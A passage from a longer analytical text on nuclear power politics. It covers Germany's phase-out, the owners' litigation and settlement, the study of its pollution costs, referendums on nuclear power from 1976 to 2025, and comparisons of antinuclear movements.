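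The plan faced its hardest test in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) notes that Germany had been buying 55 percent of its natural gas, 35 percent of its crude oil and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. After the invasion, gas deliveries shrank and electricity prices soared. The three reactors still running were due to close on 31 December.

The government was divided. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, reluctantly agreed to keep two of the three reactors on standby until the middle of April. Christian Lindner, the Free Democrat finance minister, wanted all three to run well into 2024. According to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*, Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD settled the argument in October by using his power to set government policy. All three could run until 15 April 2023 and would then close.

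By April 2023 the public had changed its mind. In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59 percent thought closing the last reactors was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right. If Germans had held a referendum that month, the reactors might well have stayed open.

The German government kept to its decision when the substitute became expensive, apparently against the wishes of most voters. The Greens were in the coalition and would have found a longer extension very hard to accept. The owners had prepared for closure for eleven years and had not ordered new fuel. Closure also removed less electricity than it would have in 2011, since the three remaining reactors supplied only about 6 percent of the country's total. Nobody knows whether a government would have closed all 17 reactors in the middle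 of a gas crisis.

### What the owners claimed and what they got

The reactors' owners fought the 2011 decisions in several courts. At one stage they had filed 14 complaints against the federal government and seven against state governments, according to an AFP report in Energy Daily. Their claims totaled about 19 billion euros, according to a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung figure that Clean Energy Wire cited when the Constitutional Court ruled on the main case.

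Vattenfall, the Swedish state company that part-owned the reactors at Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had an additional legal route because it was a foreign investor. In 2012 it took Germany to a tribunal in Washington that arbitrates disputes between investors and governments, and asked for 4.7 billion euros. The claim later grew to about 6 billion, and Germany spent 21.7 million on its defence, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government’s nuclear phase-out*.

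In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the companies' argument that the 2011 law had expropriated them. Expropriation always requires compensation under the German constitution, but it means that the state or someone else acquires the property, according to the court's press release on the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). Nobody had acquired the plants. The companies still owned them, though they could no longer use them to make electricity.

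A limit on the use of property can still be unconstitutional if it is disproportionate, and the judges examined each of the companies' losses separately. The largest was the loss of the twelve-year extension, for which they awarded nothing. Politicians had granted the extra years as a matter of policy, and the companies had done nothing to earn them. Three months was also too short for the companies to adapt fully to the extension.

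The allowances of 2002 had stronger protection because the companies had received them in exchange for giving up unlimited licences. Most owners could use up their allowances before the new closing dates, but RWE and Vattenfall could not. Part of RWE's allowance came from Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor on the Rhine that had stopped in 1988, after little more than two years, because a court found its permit unlawful. RWE had received that part in a settlement in which it dropped a claim for damages over the reactor. The judges ruled that parliament had to let the two companies use their allowances or compensate them.

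They also ordered compensation for investments that parliament had encouraged and then made worthless within months. This covered money that owners had put into their plants between 8 December 2010, when the extension became law, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium.

The companies pointed out that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The judges accepted this but thought it did not matter much. They held that when the use of a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance, parliament may give weight to an event that changes only people's awareness of the risk. They declined to set a general rule about how far public fear can justify such measures. Still, the companies lost most of their case, even though their plants were lawful, profitable and no more dangerous than before.

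Clean Energy Wire (2016) quoted one assessment of the ruling, that the companies' billion-euro demands were "done for". RWE was pleased that the court had partly agreed with it, but said the ruling would not affect the exit itself.

Parliament needed a second attempt to carry out the judgment. A 2018 law required owners to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors before they could claim compensation from the state. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected it in 2020 (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The owners could not know which terms they would have to accept, so they had to risk either a bad sale or no compensation. The law had also not come into force, because that required a binding answer from the European Commission about state aid, and the Commission's officials had sent only an informal letter.

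The government and the companies then negotiated a settlement, which they announced in March 2021. The figures come from the Bundesumweltministerium.

| Company | For electricity it could no longer produce (million euros) | For devalued investments (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285 | 142.5 |

The compensation totals about 2.43 billion euros, or roughly 29 euros for each person living in Germany. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including the one in Washington, and gave up the right to bring new ones. More than half of the money went to Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state. Sweden had earlier compensated the owner of Barsebäck for closing two reactors.

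The settlement was about an eighth of the 19 billion that the companies had reportedly claimed. It was smaller still compared with what they had expected to earn from the extension. The 17 reactors had a combined capacity of about 20,500 megawatts. Assume again that they would have run 80 percent of the time:

20,500 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × 12 years ≈ 1.7 billion megawatt-hours

That output would have been worth about 24 billion euros at the lower of the settlement's two prices, 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour, and about 57 billion at the higher, 33.22 euros. Both figures overstate its value in 2011, because much of the income would have come many years later and the fuel tax would have reduced it, but even a fraction of 24 billion euros is a large sum to lose without compensation.

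The owners recovered more money in another case. In 2017 the Constitutional Court struck down the fuel tax because the federal parliament had no power to levy a tax of that kind. The companies got back more than 6 billion euros, over twice as much as they later received for the phase-out. E.ON alone had paid about 2.8 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *German high court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal*. The refund was not compensation for the closures, and a better-drafted tax would have survived. The companies also had to pay 23.6 billion euros into a state fund for storing nuclear waste. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this was 6.2 billion more than they had set aside, but they are no longer responsible for the cost of storage.

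Overriding the owners was therefore cheap for the German state, and the agreement of 2000 was a major reason. Once the companies had traded unlimited licences for fixed allowances, they could claim little beyond those allowances. A government that had closed all 19 reactors in 1998 without an agreement would have had a much weaker case. Austria paid nothing to the owners of Zwentendorf, which were mostly public companies. Germany overrode large private companies and still paid them only a small part of what they had hoped to earn.

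### The study of what replaced the reactors

Most of the cost fell on people who had no claim against the state. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that the phase-out cost German society between 3 and 8 billion euros a year. Even the lower annual figure exceeds the whole settlement with the owners.

The three economists had to work out which power stations ran more because the reactors had closed. Fuel prices, demand and the number of wind turbines and solar panels also changed, so comparing the years before and after 2011 was not enough. The economists used hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning algorithm to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, the amount of renewable power and the limits of the transmission network.

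They then compared two scenarios for every hour. In one, the reactors closed, as they did in reality. In the other, the reactors kept running after 2011, so other plants had less demand to meet. The difference between the two gave the extra output of each remaining plant, and with it the extra fuel burned and pollution emitted.

Coal-fired plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Wind turbines and solar panels produce whatever the weather allows, so they cannot raise their output in a given hour to replace a reactor. Coal and gas plants can, and in those years coal was usually cheaper. Germany exported more electricity than it imported throughout the 2010s, so the increase in net imports mostly meant that it sold less to its neighbours than it would have with the reactors running. Their power stations had to generate more as a result.

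Air pollution was the largest cost of the phase-out, which also made electricity more expensive to produce and raised wholesale prices. Coal plants emit fine particles and gases that contribute to heart and lung disease. In a 2019 working paper, the same three economists estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70 percent of it from these deaths. The rest was mainly the higher cost of producing electricity and the damage from additional carbon dioxide.

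That 12 billion dollars was about 10.7 billion euros, and the top of the range published in 2022 is a quarter below that. The working paper covered the years up to 2017, while the published version runs to 2019. The published version also allows for the possibility that the phase-out sped up investment in renewable energy, which would have reduced the need for coal. Coal and imports still replaced most of the lost output.

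The totals also depend heavily on the value placed on a life. In the working paper, 1,100 deaths account for 70 percent of the 12 billion dollar total, or about 7.6 million dollars per death. Economists derive such values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, and estimates differ widely. At 4 million dollars per death, the total for the same number of deaths would drop to about 8 billion dollars.

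The eight reactors that closed in 2011 had a capacity of about 8,400 megawatts and would have produced some 59 million megawatt-hours a year at the usual 80 percent of capacity. Divided by that lost output, a social cost of 3 to 8 billion euros a year comes to 50 to 135 euros per megawatt-hour, or somewhat less if the three reactors that closed between 2015 and 2019 are included. The state paid RWE and Vattenfall 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour, so by this reckoning the phase-out harmed the public more than it harmed the owners.

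Jarvis and colleagues compared these costs with the benefits of closure, which are a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefits were greater.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the overestimate would have to be. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, and four of them, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had released large amounts of radioactivity. If German reactors were equally dangerous, eight of them would have a serious accident about once in 450 years:

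8 × 4 ÷ 14,500 ≈ 0.0022 accidents a year

In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about 180 billion euros. Multiplying that by 0.0022 gives an expected accident cost of about 0.4 billion euros a year, far below even the low estimate of 3 billion for the annual cost of closure. For closure to break even, an accident would have to cost around 1.4 trillion euros. That is high but not absurd for a densely populated country, especially since the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout out to sea. But the calculation treats German reactors as equally dangerous to Chernobyl's, which had no proper containment building.

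### What defenders of the phase-out reply

Defenders of the closure start from the Fukushima accident. Michael Sailer of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, recalls that before it, many supporters of nuclear power claimed a disaster like Chernobyl could not happen in a reactor of Western design. It then happened in Japan, one of the world's most technically advanced countries, and about 120,000 people had to leave their homes. If experts were wrong about that, their estimates of the probability of an accident may be wrong too. Estimates based on past accident rates avoid that problem, but they rest on very few accidents.

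They also point to the age and condition of the plants. The eight reactors that closed in 2011 had started up between 1974 and 1984, and two of them, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had barely run since a fire and a short circuit in 2007. Under the 2002 law, most of the eight would have used up their allowance by about 2012 unless their owners transferred more. The study compares the closures with a scenario in which the reactors keep running throughout the 2010s, which is close to Merkel's 2010 extension. The cost of her reversal was much smaller when measured against the 2002 law. The age argument is weaker for the last three reactors, which were about 35 years old when they closed, because Sweden expects to run reactors from the same decade for at least 60 years.

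The strongest reply is that wind and solar power replaced the reactors and a good deal of coal power as well. Between 2010 and 2024, Germany's annual production from renewable sources rose by about 180 terawatt-hours, more than the 140 a year that the reactors had produced, and coal power fell by more than half.

This is true, but it does not refute the study, because the same wind turbines and solar panels could have replaced still more coal if the reactors had kept running. The reply works only if Germany would have built far less wind and solar power without the phase-out. That is possible, because the 2010 extension would have left less room in the market for new producers, and the parties that wanted to close reactors were also the keenest on renewables. Jarvis and colleagues allowed for some effect of this kind. Nobody can measure it precisely, because it depends on what later governments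 would have done.

A further objection is that carbon dioxide emissions may have risen by less in Europe as a whole than in Germany. The European Union limits the total number of emissions permits for power stations, so when German coal plants used more permits, they left fewer for plants elsewhere. This objection does not apply to the deaths from air pollution, which make up most of the cost.

Deschenes suggests several reasons why the phase-out was popular despite its costs. The antinuclear movement had existed since the 1970s, and many Germans remembered the fear after Chernobyl. People can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. He also thinks the public may have lacked information about the costs and benefits, though people can be well informed and still fear a catastrophe more than a steady loss of life.

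A later estimate makes a harsher assumption about what replaced the lost nuclear power. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, published in 2025 by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, blames the phase-out for about 24,000 premature deaths and 74 billion euros' worth of additional carbon dioxide, or about 1,800 euros per household. WePlanet valued the carbon dioxide at 78 euros a tonne, which implies about 950 million tonnes. Coal plants typically emit about a tonne per megawatt-hour, so generating about 950 terawatt-hours from coal would emit that much. German reactors produced roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours less between 2011 and 2025 than they would have at their 2010 level. WePlanet must therefore have assumed that coal replaced almost all of the lost output.

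That assumption is too strong, because Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a substantial part of the lost nuclear output, and coal plants have been closing since. So the estimate of 24,000 deaths is better read as an upper limit. But the lower estimates also imply thousands of deaths over the decade. In Austria, Sweden and Italy, too few reactors closed or never opened for their loss to cause harm on this scale.

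### Why a closed reactor is hard to reopen

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake. Before the election, his party promised to look into restarting the most recently closed reactors, but its coalition agreement with the SPD did not include a restart.

In June 2026 a group of former nuclear plant managers and engineers argued in a letter to Merz that a restart was still "a technically feasible and sensible option". The letter, described in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), relied on a new study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. According to the study, up to 14 reactors could return to service, and their electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without state support.

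Fourteen is surprisingly high. Only nine German reactors have closed since 2015, so at least five of the fourteen must have last run in 2011 or earlier. The study assumes that dismantling will stop in January 2027, when these reactors will have been out of use for almost sixteen years.

The signatories of the letter admit that the owners are not interested. They blame how the electricity market is organised, and say that only nuclear law keeps other investors away. They want parliament to amend the law, simplify the permits and suspend dismantling. An investor would also have to trust the next government not to close the plants again, but German policy changed direction in 2002, 2010 and 2011.

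Restarting a closed reactor becomes more expensive each year as dismantling proceeds. Since 2017 the law has required owners to start dismantling a reactor without delay once it closes. They remove the used fuel and flush the pipes around the reactor with chemicals to reduce the radioactivity. Then workers cut up the pumps, pipes and steam generators, and finally the reactor vessel. Early in this process, an owner who wanted to restart the reactor would mainly have to buy fuel, rehire staff and renew inspections. Later the owner would need large new components, which take years to manufacture. Once the vessel was unusable, the owner would in effect have to build a new reactor inside the existing building.

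Some sites have already lost their cooling towers. At Philippsburg in Baden-Württemberg, demolition crews blew up both towers in May 2020, five months after the last reactor there had stopped, because the network operator needed the space for a converter station that brings wind power from the north. The towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria came down in October 2025. A new owner could replace cooling towers, but at Philippsburg the converter station now stands in their place.

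Zwentendorf was still intact when Austria's parliament reconsidered the ban in 1985, but German politicians who want to reverse the exit have no intact plant. According to the study, a reversal will remain possible for several years, because even reactors in an advanced state of dismantling could be rebuilt, but further damage will raise the cost.

Calls for a return to nuclear power have continued. In November 2026 the expert council of R21, a German think tank, urged the government to give it a larger role, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). Even with a majority in parliament, supporters would now have to find a company willing to rebuild or replace the reactors, whereas in 2010 Merkel only had to let the owners keep running them.

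## Votes that nuclear power won, or lost only in part, 1976 to 2025

Opponents of nuclear power have lost more votes than they have won. People who cite nuclear power as a precedent usually mention Austria, Italy and Germany, where the opponents won. Those cases show that a public can stop reactors, but not how often it does so when it has the chance.

### American votes and the closure of Rancho Seco

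In June 1976, two years before Austria's vote, Californians voted on Proposition 15, an initiative that citizens had put on the ballot by collecting signatures. According to the official ballot summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, it would restrict reactors indirectly, by setting two conditions. Federal law limited what a reactor's owner had to pay after an accident. If that limit still applied after a year, nobody could build new reactors, and existing ones could run at no more than 60 percent of full power. After five years, existing reactors would have to cut their power by 10 percent annually unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that the safety and waste systems worked.

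California voters rejected Proposition 15 in June 1976 by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430, or 67.5 percent to 32.5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that was building two reactors, wrote in *California's Proposition 15* that voters apparently found the measure too drastic. The campaign against it had emphasised higher costs and lost jobs. *Evaluating nuclear power*, by the research organisation RAND, gives a simpler explanation, that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development and voted accordingly. That November, voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington also rejected limits on nuclear power.

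Nuclear power won the California vote by two to one but still lost much of what was at stake, as the state has started no new nuclear plant since. In 1976 the legislature passed a milder restriction than the one on the ballot, forbidding new plants until the federal government has approved a technology for permanent disposal of high-level waste. That condition still applied in 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Power Initiative (2016)*.

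In June 1989 voters in Sacramento, California, became the first anywhere to close a working reactor. The Rancho Seco plant belonged to the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned utility with an elected board. A measure to keep the plant running lost by 53.4 percent to 46.6, on a turnout of about 40 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. The result was not binding, but most board members had promised to respect it, and the plant shut down the next day.

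Rancho Seco supplied over a third of the district's electricity, according to The Press' *Locals force nuclear power plant to close* (1989), but it had never worked well. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *30 years ago, voters forced shutdown of Rancho Seco nuclear plant*, operators lost control in 1985 when the reactor cooled too quickly, and the plant then stood idle for 27 months. It had produced only 40 percent as much electricity as expected, at twice the market price, and customers' rates had doubled, according to TIME's *Shutting Down Rancho Seco*. The head of the campaign to close it said this was the first debate over a nuclear plant to focus on economics rather than safety.

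Voters may therefore have saved money by closing it. The saving would be smaller if the "twice the market price" included the debt from building the plant, which customers would still owe after it closed. At least one group of investors made a 250-million-dollar proposal to buy and run the plant, which the district rejected three months after the vote, according to Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989). The district bought electricity from neighbouring utilities instead, and later put a gas-fired plant and a solar field on the site.

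*Ranch Seco* (1989), an article in the journal Energy Economist, reported that nuclear power had won fifteen American referendums before the Sacramento vote, and suggested that Sacramento might be a special case.

### Switzerland's pause and its refusal to set closing dates

Switzerland has voted on nuclear power more often than any other country. Its citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. To pass, the amendment must win a majority of all votes and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states.

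In February 1979, three months after Austria's referendum, the Swiss voted on an initiative to make licences for nuclear plants depend on regional votes. Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues (2025) write in *Dossier*, a chronicle of Swiss nuclear votes, that it would probably have kept further plants from starting, because opposition was so strong in some regions. The initiative lost by 965,927 votes to 920,480. In 1984, 55 percent of voters rejected a ban on any plants after Leibstadt, the country's fifth reactor. Nearly half of those who voted No did so because they favoured nuclear power, and slightly more saw no alternative to it, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums.

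On 23 September 1990, Swiss voters decided two initiatives that opponents of nuclear power had launched after Chernobyl. One proposed a ten-year moratorium on new plants. The other proposed banning new plants and closing the existing ones as soon as possible. The moratorium passed by 946,077 votes to 789,209 (54.5 percent in favour), while the phase-out lost by 915,739 to 816,289 (47.1 percent in favour). The official returns are in the Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991).

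Two of the three cantons with working reactors split the same way. In Bern, home of the Mühleberg plant, 56.7 percent voted for the moratorium but only 48.4 percent for the phase-out. In Solothurn, where the Gösgen plant stands, the shares were 52.5 and 42.6 percent. Aargau, which had the other three reactors, rejected both.

*Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (Menzi 2010) reports that supporters of the moratorium wanted time to study alternatives. The country gave up little under the moratorium. Its original target was a plant planned at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, where opponents had occupied the site for almost two months in 1975. By the time of the vote, the developers had given up that project. Plans for two other plants, Graben and Verbois, remained, but nobody had started building them.

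The moratorium ran out in 2000. In May 2003, 58.4 percent of voters rejected an initiative to renew it for another ten years, and 66.3 percent rejected a phase-out. Power companies applied to build three new plants in 2008, but the government halted the process after Fukushima.

In November 2016 the Greens asked Swiss voters to set closing dates for the country's five reactors. Mühleberg and both Beznau reactors would have closed in 2017, Gösgen in 2024 and Leibstadt in 2029. In its summary for voters, *Popular Initiative “For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme”*, the government warned that renewable sources could not replace the reactors in time. It said Switzerland would have to import electricity, often from coal-fired plants, and taxpayers might have to compensate the reactors' owners. The initiative lost by 1,300,860 votes to 1,099,409.

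In a survey after the vote, 76 percent of voters said they favoured giving up nuclear power. Four-fifths of the No voters thought the timetable was unrealistic and would endanger the electricity supply. *Zusammenfassung der VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (Lutz and Lebert, 2017) concluded that No voters objected more to the speed of the exit than to the exit itself. Six months after the vote, 58.2 percent of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe. The Mühleberg plant closed in 2019 because its owner no longer thought it worth the investment.

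### The vote on the Swiss ban in February 2027

The Swiss ban on new plants is still in force, but voters will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026, in response to an initiative called "Stop the Blackout". The initiative's sponsors withdrew it on condition that the new law takes effect. The Greens, Social Democrats, Green Liberals and some members of the Centre party then forced a referendum on the law by submitting more than 131,800 signatures. Because this is an ordinary law, a simple majority of voters will decide it, and this time a No vote will keep the ban.

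Both sides argue mainly about winter electricity supply. Nuclear power supplies just under 30 percent of the electricity Switzerland generates. Last winter the country had to import about a fifth of the electricity it used, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Supporters of new plants say the shortfall will grow as the old ones close. Opponents reply that solar power already produces more than two terawatt-hours in winter and that spending on reactors would take money away from renewables.

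Lifting the ban would not lead to a new reactor soon. The power company Axpo, which owns the Beznau nuclear plant, calls the change symbolic, and a nuclear engineer at the Paul Scherrer Institute expects no construction before 2040, according to Brussels Signal's *Switzerland wants to overturn ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). As in Italy, voters and parliament can permit reactors, but construction still depends on someone being willing to pay for it.

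### Kazakhstan and Taiwan

Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium, but its people have reason to fear nuclear technology because the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons there. On 6 October 2024 the government asked them, "Do you agree with the construction of a nuclear power plant in Kazakhstan?" According to the official results in Kazinform's *Referendum result* (2024), turnout was 63.7 percent, and 5,561,937 people, or 71.1 percent of those who took part, agreed.

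The result is poor evidence of what Kazakhs wanted. The authorities cracked down on activists who opposed the plant, according to RFE/RL's *Amid Clampdown On Dissent, Kazakh Voters 'Support' Nuclear Power Plant*. Mazorenko, Kurmangazinova and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear referendum disheartens Kazakhstan’s opposition*, reported widespread violations at the polls. Preliminary turnout was 25.4 percent in Almaty, the largest city, compared with 82.5 percent in the Kyzylorda region, according to Usmanova (2024), in *Kazakhstan reveals preliminary results of voter turnout at nuclear power plant referendum*. A free vote might also have approved the plant.

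Taiwan's vote was free, but the antinuclear side won with fewer votes because the pro-nuclear side missed a turnout threshold. The government had been closing reactors as their 40-year licences expired, and the last one, Maanshan 2, stopped on 17 May 2025. It had supplied about 3 percent of the island's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. On 23 August, Taiwan voted on whether the plant should continue operating if the authorities found no safety concerns.

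Taiwanese voters backed restarting a reactor by 4,341,432 votes to 1,511,693 (IFES, 2025). But the proposal also needed the support of a quarter of registered voters, about 5 million (Dalton, 2025, *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor*). It fell about 660,000 votes short, so the plant stayed shut. The president said Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe.

### The votes side by side

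In the table, "accident" means Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima.

| Vote | Plants at stake | Time since last accident | Plants' record | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Running and planned | None yet | No serious accident | 67.5% against limits | State law blocked new plants anyway |
| Six other US states, Nov. 1976 | Mostly planned | None yet | Varied | All rejected limits | Montana and Oregon later restricted new plants |
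| Austria, Nov. 1978 | Finished, unopened | None yet | Never ran | 50.5% against opening | Ban; plant never ran |
| Switzerland, Feb. 1979 | Planned or unfinished | None yet | Not running | 51.2% against regional votes on licences | Leibstadt opened in 1984 |
| Sweden, Mar. 1980 | Six running, six not | 1 year | Working | 38.7% for closure within ten years, 58% for slower options | All twelve ran; 2010 deadline lapsed |
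| Switzerland, Sept. 1984 | Planned | 5 years | Not built | 55% against a ban | Parliament approved Kaiseraugst in 1985 |
| Italy, Nov. 1987 | Planned | 19 months | Not built | 72–81% for repeal of three provisions | Governments also closed running plants |
| Sacramento, June 1989 | Running | 3 years | Frequent breakdowns | 53.4% for closure | Closed the next day |
| Switzerland, Sept. 1990, moratorium | Planned | 4 years | Not built | 54.5% in favour | No new plants for ten years |
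| Switzerland, Sept. 1990, phase-out | Running | 4 years | Working | 52.9% against | All five reactors stayed open |
| Switzerland, May 2003, moratorium | Mostly planned | 17 years | Not built | 58.4% against | Applications for three plants in 2008 |
| Switzerland, May 2003, phase-out | Running | 17 years | Working | 66.3% against | All five stayed open |
| Italy, June 2011 | Planned | 3 months | Not built | 94.1% for repeal | Programme ended; new law in 2026 |
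| Switzerland, Nov. 2016 | Running | Almost 6 years | Two of five idle | 54.2% against closing dates | Owner closed one in 2019 |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Planned | 6 years | Not built | 58.2% for a law with a ban | Vote on lifting the ban in 2027 |
| Kazakhstan, Oct. 2024 | Planned | 13 years | Not built | 71.1% for building | Government chose Russia's Rosatom to lead the project |
| Taiwan, Aug. 2025 | Closed three months earlier | 14 years | 40 years of service | 74.2% for restart, but too few votes | Plant stayed shut |

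Voters seem readier to refuse new plants than to close running ones. Leaving out Taiwan, opponents won five of the ten votes that mainly concerned planned or unopened plants. They won only one of the six that would have closed or restricted running reactors, the vote on Rancho Seco. The economics are consistent with this pattern, since a working reactor is usually worth far more than a planned one. Austria is the main exception, because its voters rejected a plant that was already built.

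The count is weak evidence that the kind of plant mattered. If it made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in five. The evidence is weaker still because eight of the sixteen votes took place in Switzerland, often with the same parties and many of the same voters. Recent accidents explain the results about as well as the kind of plant does. Opponents won five of the nine votes held within about six years of an accident, and one of the other seven.

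Better evidence comes from the two days when the Swiss voted on both a moratorium and a phase-out. The moratorium won 7.4 percentage points more support than the phase-out in 1990, and 7.9 points more in 2003. The country, the date and the latest accident were the same for both questions each time, so none of these can explain the difference. But the gap was only about one voter in thirteen, and it decided the result in 1990 only because opinion was evenly divided.

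The table also omits most of the fifteen American votes before Sacramento, and including them would make opponents look weaker. It omits Lithuania, where voters opposed a planned reactor in 2012, and Bulgaria, where a majority supported one in 2013 but turnout was too low for the result to be binding. Governments and campaigners choose when to hold a vote, often because they expect to win, so even a complete list could not show how the public would vote at a randomly chosen time.

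### Wording, thresholds and timing

Some voters misunderstood the question. In a survey after the Swiss vote of February 1979, about 15 percent of No voters thought they had voted against building nuclear plants, when they had helped to defeat an antinuclear initiative. If that share held for all No voters, about 145,000 people made this mistake, three times the margin. Correcting it might not have changed the result, since the initiative also needed a majority of cantons and some Yes voters may have been confused too. *Trotz der Katastrophe von Tschernobyl* (Menzi 2010) reports that in 1990 more than a third of voters thought the phase-out initiative meant an immediate exit, although the text said only "as soon as possible". This probably lost it votes, since many opponents called it too radical.

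A proposal can also fail because it contains too much. The main aim of the Swiss moratorium initiative of 2003 was to stop new plants, and most people surveyed, including most of those who voted No, opposed new plants. But the initiative would also have allowed a referendum on any extension of a reactor's life beyond 40 years. Nearly a third of the No voters could give no reason for their choice.

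Thresholds can matter more than opinion. Taiwan's Yes votes came from 21.7 percent of the electorate. The Swiss moratorium passed in 1990 with 21.8 percent:

946,077 Yes votes ÷ 4,345,490 eligible voters ≈ 21.8 percent

In Sacramento, the votes to close the plant came from about 21 percent of registered voters. Under Taiwan's rule, opponents would have lost both of these votes. Every Swiss vote in the table would have been invalid under Italy's turnout rule. Taiwan's rule avoids one oddity of Italy's, because a No vote can never help the Yes side reach the threshold.

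The date of a referendum affects turnout, and so whether the referendum reaches its threshold. Taiwan's vote came less than a month after a major recall election, and voters were tired of going to the polls, according to Li, Ho and Chen's *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*. In November 2018, a referendum against the phase-out was held on the same day as local elections. More than half of the electorate voted, and the referendum passed. The government still kept closing reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Taiwan, China* (2025).

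## Whether protest or poor economics stopped the reactors

Most of the reactors that Western countries planned but never built were never put to a vote. Power companies and governments dropped them in the 1970s and 1980s, amid large protests, rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand than planners had expected. If protest stopped these reactors, nuclear power is a much broader precedent for public pressure than a few referendums suggest, but if the reactors would have lost money anyway, protesters stopped little of commercial value.

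### Why similar movements got different results

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the antinuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements at first faced much the same alliance of industry and officials, but had very different results. Kitschelt attributed this to differences in how open each state was to new demands and how well it could carry out its policies.

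| Country | Open to demands | Able to carry out policy | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Opponents work through the parties, and the state changes its policy |
| France | No | Yes | Opponents turn to confrontation, and the state carries on |
| United States | Yes | No | Opponents use hearings and courts, and policy stalls |
| West Germany | No | No | Opponents use both confrontation and courts, policy stalls, and pressure builds to change the political system |

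Construction delays fit the second column of the theory. By 1984 the average plant was 86 months late in the United States and 56 in West Germany, but only 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. West Germany also fits the prediction, since opponents who could not get a hearing from the established parties founded the Greens. Sweden fits less well. In 1986 it seemed to have listened to opponents, because parliament had promised to close every reactor by 2010, but it did not keep that promise, as a state good at carrying out policy should have.

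Delays are also ambiguous evidence. A company that needs less electricity than it expected has its own reasons to finish a plant late, and the averages do not separate those delays from the ones opponents caused.

### Eighteen countries compared

Almost any theory can be made to fit four countries. Kolb (2006), in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared eighteen countries over the period up to the Chernobyl accident. For each country, he calculated what share of the reactors planned by industry or government never ran or had to close. He also scored the strength of the protests from 0 to 8 and the conflict among political parties from 0 (near-consensus for nuclear power) to 3 (a major party actively opposed to it).

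Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had no nuclear industry when their antinuclear movements began, and all four gave up their reactor plans entirely. The table shows the other fourteen countries.

| Country | Strength of protest (0–8) | Conflict among parties (0–3) | Share of programme stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 44 |
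| United States | 7 | 2 | 40 |
| Spain | 5 | 3 | 39 |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 34 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Finland | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Britain | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| France | 8 | 0 | 0 |

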